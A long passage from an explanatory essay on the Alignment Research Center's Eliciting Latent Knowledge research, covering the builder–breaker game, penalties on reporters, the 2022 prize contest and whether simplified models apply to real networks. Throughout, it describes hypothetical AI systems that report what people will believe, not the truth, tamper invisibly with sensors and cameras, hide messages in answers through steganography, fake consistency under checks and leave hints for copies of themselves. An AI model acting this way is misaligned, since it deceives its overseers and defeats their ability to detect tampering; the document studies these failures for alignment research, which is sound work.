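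The builder tries five penalties, and the breaker has an answer to each, though some of the answers are much weaker than others.

### Simpler reporters

The direct translator looks simpler than the human simulator. To answer questions about the diamond, the direct translator needs a rule for finding diamonds in the predictor's Bayes net, whereas the human simulator needs a description of the whole human Bayes net and a way of doing inference in it. The builder therefore penalises complexity, for example with weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small.

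The builder can increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator then needs rules for only a few concepts, while the human simulator still needs the whole human model. Even one trustworthy answer would help, because the builder could train a general reporter that had to agree with it.

The breaker supposes that the predictor's Bayes net is very big. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human net, so it stays the same as the predictor grows. The translator, however, may need more and more complicated rules. For example, counting the people in the room from the predictor's physical model gets harder as the model's basic concepts change from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields.

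In this illustration with made-up numbers, the human simulator takes 1 million parameters, and the translator takes one parameter for every 1,000 nodes in the predictor's net:

| Nodes in the predictor's net | Human simulator's parameters | Direct translator's parameters | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 100,000 | Direct translator |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1 million | Tie |
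| 10 billion | 1 million | 10 million | Human simulator |

More generally, if the penalty is *c* for the human simulator and *k* for the translator for each of the predictor's *n* nodes, it favours the human simulator once *n* is greater than *c*/*k*. Asking a narrower question reduces *k*, so the penalty works for larger predictors, but it still fails when *n* is large enough.

Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example isn't particularly realistic. It also couldn't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but the breaker only needs it to continue until the translator is more complex than the human simulator. They add that the inner workings of existing neural networks already look complicated enough for translation to be quite complex.

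The human simulator might also incur a smaller penalty than the table suggests. The predictor has to forecast videos with people in them, so it already needs a good model of how people behave, which the reporter might reuse. Christiano considered this possibility when he first wrote about the problem. He and his coauthors leave it out of the game because a reporter that couldn't reuse the predictor's model could still build its own model of a person if that was simpler than translating.

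### Faster reporters

The builder next penalises computation time. The human simulator has to do inference in the human Bayes net to answer even one question, whereas the translator might only have to look up the answer.

The breaker could try using an enormous predictor again. If the predictor's net has 10 trillion nodes, the translator might have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question, which takes a long time even if it does very little with each. But this defeats the penalty only if the human simulator's running time stays fixed as the predictor grows, and the builder can challenge that assumption.

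The breaker can't assume that the human simulator does exact inference with a fixed, feasible amount of computation, because exact inference would require deciphering encrypted messages. The human simulator does the best inference it can, so its running time isn't necessarily fixed.

The builder can try to exploit a difference in how much work the two reporters have to do. The predictor has already done a lot of inference to forecast the video, and the translator may be able to reuse the results, while the human simulator has to start again from the video. A bigger predictor might do more of the work in advance, which would increase the translator's advantage.

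The breaker replies that the human simulator only has to solve problems where failure would lose it points in training, and messages that the translator can't read either aren't among them. If all the other training questions are fairly easy, the human simulator can answer them in a fixed amount of time and wins again once the predictor is big enough.

To win the round, the builder would need training questions that are very hard to answer by human reasoning from the video but much easier for a reporter that can use what the predictor has computed. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to construct such a dataset but can't rule one out. They say this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, and leave the idea open for further research.

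In its contest announcement, ARC lets the breaker assume that a person questioning the reporter can't think of any questions that need hard inference. But ARC can't rule out that the designer of the training method will find a trick for generating such questions, so the breaker's story depends partly on nobody finding such a trick.

### Using the predictor's earlier results

The predicted video comes at the end of the predictor's computation. A reporter that needs the video to locate the diamond seems suspicious, since the predictor must have worked out what happened to the diamond before predicting what the camera would show. The builder's third penalty therefore applies to reporters that depend on late, or "downstream", results.

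The reporter selects which of the predictor's internal results to read, and the builder penalises it for all the computation the predictor needed to produce them. The builder also penalises the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself without penalty.

Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards. The direct translator can answer "no" to "Is the diamond in the room?" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has predicted whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe. The direct translator therefore gets the lower penalty.

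The breaker changes the order of events so that a very competent robber first tampers with the camera, making it always show the diamond safely on its pedestal. The robber leaves no clue that a person could notice, and will steal the diamond later only if nobody can detect the theft. When the tampering happens, the predictor hasn't yet determined whether the robber will take the diamond, but its results so far are enough to show that people won't believe it was stolen.

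The penalty can encourage a reporter to take advantage of this. If the predictor is huge, each further result takes a lot of computation, so a reporter does well to read the results gradually and stop once it has a good argument for an answer. The builder wants it to say that the diamond is in the room only when it finds an argument that this is true. But it can often stop sooner if it also accepts an argument that people will *believe* the diamond is there. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training data, where people's beliefs about the diamond are correct, training can favour it. In the robber's case, the reporter answers that the diamond is safe before the predictor has worked out whether the theft will happen.

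Even without a human robber, the SmartVault's search for good-looking plans might find one that tampers first, because this reporter fails to mention that kind of tampering.

The breaker has a stronger case here than in the round on computation time, because the order of events is easy to imagine and the bad reporter follows a definite rule. The story still depends on the assumptions that a huge predictor makes waiting a serious disadvantage and that the shortcut helps somewhere in training, but neither seems far-fetched.

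The builder could instead limit how many of the predictor's internal results the reporter reads, as several entrants to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest suggested. The reply in ARC's *ELK prize results*, published in March 2022, has the same structure as the story about the robber: it may take fewer results to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true. The builder could also decide in advance which results the reporter may read for each question. The breaker then supposes that the predictor keeps a list of statements in its own internal language, and that each fact's position depends on the order in which the predictor noticed it, so an honest reporter wouldn't know where to look.

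### Reporters that fit only one predictor

The builder's fourth penalty is for reporters that work with too many predictors. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes have the same value, which makes sense only if those nodes represent the right things. If somebody rearranges the predictor's net, the translator's answers become meaningless. The human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that represents the video in the same way.

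To apply the penalty, the builder first has to define when a reporter "works" with a predictor. Roughly, it works if a person who sees the predicted video finds the reporter's answers plausible. The builder can't count every predictor that passes this test, but can estimate the number from how hard it is to find one. In Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode, training searches for a simple alternative predictor that works with the same reporter. The penalty is the reporter's own complexity plus however much more complex the real predictor is than the alternative.

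The idea is that a good translator also describes part of the predictor, just as a French–English dictionary contains a lot of information about French. Suppose, in made-up units, that the predictor has a complexity of 100. The translator has a complexity of 30, but any predictor that works with it must have a complexity of at least 25, so only the other 75 units are added to the translator's penalty. The human simulator has a complexity of 10 and works with very simple predictors, so nearly all 100 units are added to its penalty. The translator's total of 105 is lower than the human simulator's total of about 110, even though the translator is three times as complex.

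The breaker's bad reporter memorises what the predictor should look like. Before each answer, it spot-checks a random part of the predictor. If the part matches, the reporter answers like the human simulator, and if not, it gives a nonsensical answer. It therefore works with only one predictor and does very little extra computation.

In the example, memorising the predictor costs 100, so the bad reporter's total is still 110 and the translator wins. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is simple to describe. If the predictor costs only 5, the totals change:

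| Reporter | Its own complexity | Predictor complexity it doesn't account for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Ordinary human simulator | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Human simulator that has memorised the predictor | 15 | 0 | 15 |

However well the translator describes the predictor, it can't reduce complexity by more than the predictor's own 5 units. But to keep winning the first two rounds, the breaker also needs a predictor with a huge number of nodes. A Bayes net can be both simple and huge only if the same few parameters are reused throughout it. Low-level physics could be like this, because its many atoms all follow the same laws.

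The Game of Life, devised by John Conway, gives the breaker a more exact example. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

In the example, the grid is the whole world. People can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the changing counts by imagining objects. An object they call D has size 5 and moves diagonally, while one they call E has size 13 and moves along the rows or columns. They call confusing patterns "Active" or "Stable", and have noticed that an Active object becomes Stable on 10% of steps. The predictor uses cells instead of objects. It takes possible histories of every cell, discards those that don't fit what people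 have observed, and uses the rest to forecast the counts.

Someone then asks how likely it is that there is a D at a certain place and time. The translator converts "D" into a pattern of cells and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern appears there. The human simulator takes the predicted counts, works out what objects a person would infer from them, and gives the probability that person would assign to a D being there.

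The breaker now makes the objects bigger. If a D had a million cells, a person could still describe it as something that moves diagonally, but the translator would need to know the whole pattern and check every cell. The translator's complexity and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells, while the human simulator's may grow more slowly, so past some size the human simulator is both simpler and faster. But the rules for the cells haven't changed and still fit in a few lines.

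The Game of Life makes this story unusually precise, but it leaves out that a predictor must know which starting arrangements of cells are likely, as well as the rules. In a realistic world, this would include everything the predictor knows about human psychology, which isn't simple. Christiano and colleagues reply that both reporters contain a full account of how people answer questions, so both describe this part of the predictor equally well. The translator would have to make up for its extra complexity elsewhere. They don't think the penalty can solve the problem, but they acknowledge that "the question isn't completely settled".

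The memorising reporter also has a weakness, because removing the spot check turns it back into an ordinary human simulator. Two contest entries therefore penalised reporters that could easily be retrained to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied with a scrambled version of the reporter, in which finding and removing the check is as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

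### Comparing answers across situations

The human simulator considers each situation separately and gives the answer that a person would find convincing. The builder's last penalty applies if its answers across situations are inconsistent. For example, people might compare two episodes with nearly identical actions and videos, in which tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably simulating a person.

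The builder can also look for strange patterns across many answers. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, some of the SmartVault's plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and eventually the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and predicts tampering in 49% of these cases. People may notice the memory access but don't know why it matters, so they predict tampering in only 1%. Both predict that the vault will stop the robber in 1% of cases. The resulting probability that the diamond will look safe is therefore about 50% for the predictor and about 2% for people.

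The human simulator explains the predictor's videos as a person would. In the half of the cases where the diamond looks safe, a person would think that tampering and a successful defence were equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports each in about 25% of all cases. It hardly ever reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time.

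The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, and treats the two as independent. The builder can therefore penalise the suspicious negative correlation in the human simulator's answers. Honest answers might also be negatively correlated, for instance if the vault had only enough resources to do one or the other, but the correlation would be stronger in the human simulator's answers.

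To avoid this penalty, a bad reporter has to consider whether its answer is consistent with those it would give in other situations. If the builder selects those situations at random, there are far too many combinations to prepare for. Police use a similar method when they question two suspects in separate rooms, since each suspect's story has to fit whatever the other is saying. Complexity theorists have proved that a questioner with little computing power can check many more claims this way than by questioning one witness. The builder hopes that honesty will be the easiest way to stay consistent.

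The breaker supposes that the reporter learns to look consistent instead. Christiano and colleagues suspect this is always possible, because people usually can't establish the truth from consistency alone and also need a preference for simple explanations to choose between equally consistent stories. Christiano and colleagues also think there are probably worlds in which the bad reporter can cheat quickly, because the checks depend mostly on the human model and not on the enormous predictor.

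They sketch one way the reporter could cheat in the memory example. It starts with the human simulator's answers, looks for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjusts its answers in the opposite direction. To do this, it needs to know whether people expect the diamond to look safe too often or too rarely. It could find out by running the predictor on many inputs, but that would be slow.

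The breaker therefore adds a model of intermediate size. If the human net has size *N*, this model might have size 2*N* and the predictor 1,000,000,000,000*N*. The intermediate model can identify the human mistake, and the reporter can run it thousands of times with much less computation than translating from the predictor would take.

No one had worked out this cheating strategy in full. Christiano and colleagues say they would want to write out the checks and the strategy precisely, and confirm that the strategy gets a low loss, before concluding that a particular version of the penalty fails. They call their general argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives the direct translator a large advantage.

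### An all-or-nothing rule and uneven counterexamples

The breaker wins all five rounds under the criterion. A stricter standard of plausibility could have changed some of these results, though not the result of the game's first round. If the breaker had to describe a bad reporter in full and show that it scored at least as well as the honest one, the consistency check would have survived in 2021. The builder might also have won the round on computation time if the breaker had to show that no dataset could make the human simulator slow. Under the actual rules, the builder had to find a dataset that did, and couldn't.

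The rule doesn't distinguish narrow wins from clear ones, so the researchers noted the difference in their comments and let it guide what they worked on next. The Alignment Research Center also used this distinction to judge contest entries, awarding prizes to proposals that the breaker could defeat only with a "substantive additional pessimistic assumption". It doubted one of its own counterexamples to a prize-winning idea because the simplest version of the bad strategy would have to list every possible world, which might take far too much computation.

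Christiano and colleagues also saw a way to use penalties that nearly worked. The winning reporter can be dishonest, as long as translation is useful enough to it that it has to learn to translate. The reporter in the robber story may be like this, since it looks for evidence of where the diamond really is as well as evidence of what people will believe. If the builder knew the reporter's dishonest shortcuts, they could train a translator to work alongside them and then remove the shortcuts.

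In practice, the builder won't know the shortcuts in advance. Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization to find them. People with AI assistants would try to score as well as possible under the penalty, using whatever information proved most helpful in training, including how to translate. The same people could later use that information to answer truthfully. The researchers thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to rely on knowledge of translation.

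The penalties would also help someone who had to oversee a powerful AI with very little preparation. In that situation, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that did well in training and then failed would most likely be reporting what a person would believe, so they would take one reporter's warning seriously even if all the others reported no tampering. The approach needs only one reporter to detect the problem, and an added penalty that accidentally favoured the human simulator would do less harm. They expected the approach to fail for large models that do their own learning or optimisation.

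These rounds changed the researchers' view of ELK. At first, they thought the central difficulty was finding any loss function that preferred the direct translator. By the time they finished the report, several of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure whether there was one fundamental obstacle or just many technical ones.

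They were most excited about examining *why* a reporter's answers were consistent. The direct translator's answers fit together because the predictor contains a coherent picture of the world, whereas the human simulator makes up a coherent story to explain the video. A year later, the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* developed this idea with a simpler example. Scientists have two sensors in the grid, and one often fires exactly 100 steps after the other because a glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally, has passed through both.

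The Alignment Research Center (ARC) initially hoped to define a glider by searching for the simplest explanation of most of these paired signals. ARC thought this worked better than the other ways of penalising reporters, but not in every case. By December 2022 it was instead looking for any explanation that covered nearly all the paired signals in training but not a new one. If such an explanation existed, the scientists would treat the new signal as possibly not due to a glider. But this could also flag a real glider that had formed in an unusual way, so the scientists might end up detecting anything unusual instead of gliders.

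## The 2022 prize contest and its list of counterexample features

In January and February 2022, ARC invited outsiders to play the builder, offering cash prizes for new ELK training strategies. Until then, largely the same few researchers had proposed the strategies, told the failure stories and decided which stories were plausible. Because ARC now had to tell outsiders what would count as a failure, it published a list of nine features that make a world difficult for the builder and asked for strategies that would work in a world with all nine.

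An entrant could win without solving ELK. A proposal only had to handle the counterexamples ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the test case to defeat it. In the counterexample-guided search, entrants only had to find a proposal, and ARC would look for the next bad world. A winning entry could therefore still fail the plausible failure story criterion.

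ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that met this standard. It offered $50,000 for one it hadn't considered before, if the idea seemed promising enough or ARC needed a new idea to break it. Entrants could also win by submitting a vague idea with their own new counterexample, showing why a whole category of strategies would fail. The standard could rise during the contest, because ARC might post a popular idea in the comments along with a counterexample, which later entries would also have to handle. ARC had already awarded a total of $11,000 to four earlier proposals and added the relevant counterexamples to its list.

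ARC said that the rules "aren't fully precise" and that it would award prizes at its discretion. It wanted the contest to help newcomers understand the research well enough to contribute, and encouraged them to ask questions, however "dumb". Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, recommended the contest in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, which describes the game as trying to get an AI to tell the truth in "a contrived hypothetical situation".

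### The nine features

ARC's list assumes that the predictor and the people each have a Bayes net. The human net includes everything people can learn with the help of AI assistants, as long as training the assistants stays within the computing budget. In plain words, the features are:

1. **Translation is complicated.** The predictor's concepts can be so unlike human ones that the rules for translating between them are extremely long.
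2. **The human net is simpler than the predictor's.** The gap can be as large as the breaker likes.
3. **Translation is slow.** The predictor's net is enormous, and a single human concept depends on a fixed fraction of it. If that fraction is 1% and the net has 10 trillion nodes, the translator has to deal with 100 billion nodes.
4. **Simulating a person is quick.** The human simulator can answer the training questions as well as the direct translator, with far less computation.
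5. **Beliefs can be easier to predict than facts.** The reporter sometimes finds out what people will believe before it finds out what is true.
6. **The predictor has a short description.** Its net is huge, but a few simple rules generate it, and they take less space to write down than the human net.
7. **Some tampering is invisible to people.** The predictor correctly expects it, but nothing looks suspicious in the human net.
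8. **Tampering can be impossible to discover afterwards.** For example, somebody may have disconnected the cameras and actuators from the world and connected them to a convincing simulation.
9. **Invisible tampering needn't resemble visible tampering.** People can't recognise it by its similarity to something they have caught before, and its early steps can't be used to carry out tampering that they would detect.

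Features 1 to 6 remove reasons to expect training to favour the direct translator, and most of them come from the rounds on penalties. Features 7 to 9 remove ways of catching the SmartVault without relying on the reporter.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, which responds to several ideas from before the contest, gives an extreme example of feature 9. It concerns a builder who changes one step of a hidden plan, hoping that the camera will then show something obviously impossible. In the example, the AI first computes a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that changes if any of them changes. It then installs a device that cuts the AI's power if its actions don't match the code. If anyone changes action 34,279, the AI shuts down and no tampering occurs, so the altered plan looks harmless.

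### "You get what you train for"

ARC also revealed the breaker's most general strategy, which is to suppose that "you get what you train for". If the builder trains a model to minimise a loss function *L*, the breaker imagines a model that chooses its outputs to minimise *L*. The builder then has to explain why training wouldn't produce such a model, or why the training strategy would be safe even if it did.

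Abram Demski's prize-winning entry shows how hard this can be. His strategy tests a reporter with "what if" questions. Suppose the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe. Training searches for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that changes this answer to "gone", and reruns the later parts of the prediction. A person then checks whether the reporter's other answers make sense together. With the direct translator, the change should correspond to a theft, and the other answers should describe its effects.

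The breaker replies with a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the predictor, called the signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. When somebody has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and gives the answers a person would expect in that case. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than simulating a theft, so training selects it. The answers also make sense to the person checking them. The builder's own test rewards such a reporter, so the counterexample doesn't need to assume that a neural network would learn it naturally.

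### The results

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, below the $50,000 on offer, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and some contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and it wrote that "we underestimated how much convergence there would be amongst different proposals". This convergence could mean there are few good ideas to find, but the entrants had started from the same report, with its examples and two reporters, which would lead them towards similar ideas anyway.

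The judges made "many fuzzy judgment calls", and their standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. They also warned that failing to win a prize wasn't a reliable sign that a proposal was bad.

### Predicting sensors that don't exist

One idea from before the contest was to install extra sensors and show people the readings, without having the predictor forecast them. The breaker's human simulator then works out where the sensors are, predicts their readings too, and gives the answer a person would infer from all the readings.

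The builder can also use predicted readings from sensors nobody has installed. During training, the owner puts randomly chosen sensors in the vault, and a model learns to predict a sensor's readings from its description. Later, the owner can describe hundreds of imaginary sensors and look for any whose predicted readings reveal tampering. Rohin Shah suggested a version of this idea along with a counterexample.

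The Alignment Research Center gives two reasons why the strategy might fail. During training, every description matches a real sensor. If the model later receives a description of a sensor that it can detect doesn't exist, it may treat the description as a false entry that somebody typed into the data, and predict whatever would appear in the data in that situation. The owner wanted to know what the sensor *would* have shown, but training never required the model to predict this.

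The other problem is that no sensor may be able to reveal the tampering. An AI might secretly build many tiny machines that take apart everything in the room and replace it with copies. If somebody broke one of the copied eggs, the machines would make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. In a more realistic version, the AI looks for sensors and tampers with each one it finds. It would have tampered with an imaginary sensor too, so the correct prediction for that sensor might be a false reading.

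ARC adds that "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible", and that the builder has to show they aren't.

A recipient of one of the early prizes tried to do so in the comments. To avoid asking the predictor about sensors that don't exist, the entrant suggested that another AI could write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor, and the predictor could forecast what would happen if somebody followed them. The entrant also thought that people could cover all the important kinds of sensor, since there are a limited number of ways to vary properties like wavelength, sensitivity and position. The entrant couldn't think of a case in which the tiny machines would all become active and eat a small enough sensor before it detected them. The entrant asked for a specific example of tampering that no small combination of futuristic sensors could detect, but nobody from ARC replied.

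This was a fair move because the rules of the game let the builder demand more detail. The breaker could have answered by describing how the machines get past a sensor that is already running when the first one appears. Without that explanation, the story about tiny machines is much less complete than the one about the human simulator. The more realistic story, in which the AI finds and corrupts sensors, needs less detail, but it raises the same question about timing.

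A builder could also run experiments after the AI has acted, and treat the room as suspicious if a short sequence of actions produces evidence of tampering. But an AI could also produce such evidence in an untampered room by tampering with the sensors during the experiment. The builder might hope that this would take longer than uncovering tampering that had already happened. ARC's counterexample is an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps tampering in a way that takes *N* steps to undo. The evidence appears quickly if *N* is 10, but takes 200 steps to appear if *N* is 200. An AI could tamper with an untampered room from scratch in little more than 100 steps, so the heavily tampered room would look safer than the untampered one.

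### A reporter that helps another AI

The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI. The Alignment Research Center credited 18 people with versions of it. In the most common version, the second AI uses the reporter's answers to estimate the numbers inside the predictor. The direct translator should help because its answers contain information held in the predictor, while the human simulator gives only conclusions that a person could draw from the video.

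Some entrants had tried a simpler reward for answers that vary when the predictor's state varies. A human simulator can earn that reward by using the predictor's state to choose at random among the explanations a person would find possible. Its answers then vary without usefully describing the room. Requiring the answers to help another AI was meant to prevent this.

The breaker's first reply is steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The reporter and the second AI could develop a code in which "The diamond is safe" and "The diamond's safe" convey different information about the predictor's state. If the builder allows only yes-or-no answers, the reporter can still hide a message in its answers to questions people can't check.

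A reporter may earn more reward by using its answers as a code than by answering honestly, because a code can carry more information. Suppose the honest answer to each of 20 unrelated questions of this kind is "no" 99% of the time. An honest answer then carries about 0.08 bits of information on average, so all 20 carry about 1.6 bits. A reporter that ignores the truth can send one full bit with each answer, or 20 bits in total, which is enough to distinguish more than a million states of the predictor.

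ARC thought that hidden channels like these were essentially always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that such channels defeated. Better entries also checked whether the reporter's answers were consistent with one another, which makes it harder for the reporter to choose each answer freely. To pass this check, the reporter has to hide its message in a complete and believable story about the world.

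ARC's next counterexample supposes that the reporter can easily hide information in its answers. It might do so in answers about facts that don't affect its other answers, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can stop asking about the moon, but cases of possible tampering also leave many details open. The reporter could even use its answer to "Has anybody tampered with the camera?" to encode information. ARC conceded that it might not be practical to hide information this way in general. It awarded these entries prizes because the breaker had to make an extra pessimistic assumption to defeat them.

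### Training reporters in small steps

Several winners suggested training a series of predictors, *M*₁ to *M*ₙ, each slightly more powerful than the last, with a reporter for each. Training penalises the difference between each reporter and the next, rather than penalising the final reporter's complexity.

The direct translator may be the simplest reporter for a weak predictor, so the series could start honestly. In the made-up example from the rounds on penalties, the human simulator needed 1 million parameters and the largest predictor's translator needed 10 million. If the translator grows in 1,000 steps of 10,000 parameters, each step adds far fewer parameters than switching to the simulator would, so the reporter can stay honest until the translator reaches its full size. The Alignment Research Center compares this to the optimistic view, common among machine learning researchers, that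 a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it that way.

The breaker looks for a small change in the predictor that requires a large change in the translator. A predictor of the Game of Life might start by tracking cells and later add a separate method that tracks gliders. It could give the new method very little weight at first, so the predictor would change smoothly. The translator, however, would need a complete set of rules for the new method as soon as it had to report information from that method. If those rules took 5 million parameters, adding the human simulator for that part would take fewer. ARC expected the result to be a mixture that answers honestly or dishonestly depending on how the predictor stores the relevant information.

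A builder could reply that the predictor might translate between cells and gliders as part of its forecasting, which would give the reporter a translation to copy. ARC answers that the predictor might improve its forecasts more by using the same resources for the new method. This is possible, but it adds an assumption about how predictors develop, which researchers could test by watching real networks train.

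### Disputes over what counts

In the comments on ARC's announcement, an entrant proposed training the reporter with a series of evaluators, *H*₁ to *H*₁₀₀. *H*₁ would be very easy to fool, and *H*₁₀₀ would be as good as a human. The reporter would be severely penalized whenever it repeated an evaluator's mistake. The entrant hoped the reporter would learn never to deceive anyone.

The reply was that the reporter might learn to simulate *H*₁₀₀ instead. The entrant objected that the reporter couldn't learn this because it never sees *H*₁₀₀'s answers. The counterexample's defender compared training to pulling reporters at random from a giant barrel and keeping the first one with a perfect score. A simulator of *H*₁₀₀ could be in the barrel, and the builder has to show that gradient descent won't find it. The entrant cheerfully conceded, "It's your game, you get to make the rules".

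The entrant then suggested making the target unpredictable, for instance by rewarding the reporter for agreeing with a committee of 50 experts chosen at random from 100. There are about 10²⁹ possible committees, so the reporter couldn't simulate them all separately. The entrant asked whether a counterexample would still count if the chance of training producing the bad reporter were exponentially small. The answer was that a proposal may use randomness and fail with a small probability, as long as that probability is small in every possible world.

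This clarifies what it means to ignore probability. For a strategy *a* and a tolerable risk *ε*, the builder may aim for

P(*a* fails | *w*) ≤ *ε* for every *w* in *W*.

The builder can therefore appeal to the low probability of an unlucky training run, but not to the low probability of the world *w* itself. For instance, the builder can't argue that predictors with enormous Bayes nets are rare.

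Another reader questioned the breaker's answer to consistency checks, which uses a model of intermediate size to correct suspicious patterns in the human simulator's answers. The reader expected a model only twice the size of the human net to correct just a small fraction of the net's disagreements with a predictor a trillion times as large. Someone replied that the predictor might not be much more accurate despite its size, and that the most suspicious patterns would come from the largest human mistakes, which the intermediate model would probably notice too. But they acknowledged that a check which always favoured the direct translator might survive, and that this would be exciting.

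People also argued about how much computation ARC's scrambled reporter would need. The scrambling prevents the builder from recognising a human simulator by its structure. ARC had mentioned indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that makes a program's code almost impossible to interpret, as an extreme way to do it. A commenter quoted an estimate that a standard encryption function scrambled this way would take about 272 years to run. The reply was that scrambling only multiplies the running time by a constant factor, while the breaker can make the gap between simulating a person and translating as large as they like. If scrambling makes the simulator a billion times slower, the breaker can choose a predictor for which translation is a trillion times slower. The commenter accepted this as a counterexample under the contest's rules, but still expected interpretation to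 succeed in practice.

The phrase "arbitrarily large" in the list therefore lets the breaker dismiss any objection about a fixed overhead, however high, even though that overhead could determine what happens with a real predictor of a particular size.

ARC also left some plausible failures out of the contest. One reader pointed out that a very capable reporter might defeat a consistency check by leaving hints in its surroundings for other copies of itself. ARC conceded that, in the worst case, this kind of counterexample applied to every proposal in the ELK report, but said that a proposal with no other known weakness would "definitely" win $50,000. It described setting these failures aside as "a complicated aesthetic judgment" about which problems to work on first.

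### Whether all nine features can be true together

ARC told entrants that a new strategy should work in a world with all nine features, or come with an argument that some of them are impossible or inconsistent with each other. This put a heavy burden on entrants, because a list of features can be impossible even if each one is plausible and every pair is consistent. For example, any two of the statements "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Carol" and "Carol is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three can't.

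The nine features could also be consistent but very unlikely to occur together. That wouldn't help the builder, who has to show that no possible world has all nine. The breaker could show that they are consistent by describing one such world in enough detail to check. But ARC advised anyone proposing a penalty to have at least one concrete case with all nine features in mind and to confirm that the penalty favoured the direct translator there, so entrants who followed this advice had to describe such a world themselves instead of leaving it to the breaker.

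Some of the features only seem to contradict each other. Feature 2 makes the human net simpler than the predictor's, while feature 6 makes the predictor's description simpler than the human net. Both can be true if "simple" means having few nodes in feature 2 and having a short description in feature 6. The Game of Life example from Christiano and colleagues combines them, with its huge grid and short rules, and also covers features 1 and 3. But the example has no vault and no tampering, so it doesn't show that features 7 to 9 can be true in the same world.

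A reply in the comments said that ARC always assumes the AI could find the correct translation fairly easily if it had the right incentive. This can be consistent with features 1 and 3, despite the apparent conflict, because translation can be easy for the predictor and still be harder than simulating a person. For example, if running the predictor takes 10 trillion operations, translating takes 100 billion and simulating a person takes 100 million, then translation adds only 1% to the predictor's computation but takes 1,000 times as many operations as the simulation.

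Feature 4 is harder to reconcile with the rest of the list because the person being simulated has AI assistants. A larger predictor usually means a larger training budget, and a fixed share of that budget would produce better assistants. The assisted person would then understand more, and might become much harder to simulate. The breaker's story works only if simulating this person remains easier than translation and the person still misses some of the tampering. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that simulating such a person might be too slow or complex, or might even give the right answer to every question. It said that showing this would take a "novel argument" and a way to ensure that the difficulty mattered in training.

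Nobody seems to have argued that the features conflict. ARC's summary of the results covers about 90% of the submissions and describes no proof of such a conflict. The entrant who defended hypothetical sensors came closest, but did not use the other features to argue that undetectable tampering was impossible.

Proving that features 4 and 8 couldn't both be true would still have left the builder with work to do, because the real world might have either one. A strategy would have to work both in a world where simulating people takes little compute and tampering always leaves evidence, and in a world where simulating people takes a lot of compute and tampering may leave no evidence.

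## Whether stories about simplified models apply to real networks

ARC's list describes a world in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. No trained network works this way. Christiano and colleagues expect a real predictor to combine rules of thumb, correlations, deduction, learning inside the model and methods nobody has thought of. As in the first round of the game, a proposal still fails the criterion despite this difference. But to know what the stories imply for an actual system, one has to ask whether the same failures would occur there.

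### The case for simplified models

Christiano conceded in 2021 that neural networks wouldn't in practice learn the tidy procedures in his stories. He defended the stories with three premises:

1. Powerful models will do some simple reasoning, along with much else. They will probably take steps that resemble logical deduction, updating probabilities on evidence, or modelling physics at some level of abstraction.
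2. A method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on complex reasoning.
3. No alignment proposal he had seen relied on a model being messy.

If no proposal needs messiness, a proposal that fails on a simple test case should also fail on a messier one. Christiano also argued that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have at least one part with a desirable property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand, but less likely to have the property in every part. If each part independently has a 90% chance of being understandable, all the parts are understandable 59% of the time in a model with five parts, but only about 0.5% of the time in a model with 50. A builder who needs to understand every part that could be involved in tampering is worse off with the bigger model.

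Christiano and colleagues add that it would be "weird" for a reporter to work with realistic predictors but fail with a Bayes net, since they can describe what an honest reporter would do with a Bayes net. They tried several other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them. They were less sure about models that don't reason with probabilities, but expected the basic idea to apply very widely.

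### How well the premises hold up

Some theory supports the premise that capable models will reason in this way. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of Friedl's coauthors, had earlier proved that an agent must learn the true causal structure of its environment if it is "robustly capable", meaning it acts optimally however the environment's probabilities shift. A causal structure is a graph much like the breaker's. But real networks don't act optimally under every possible shift, and the theorem covers what an agent has learned, not how it computes its answers.

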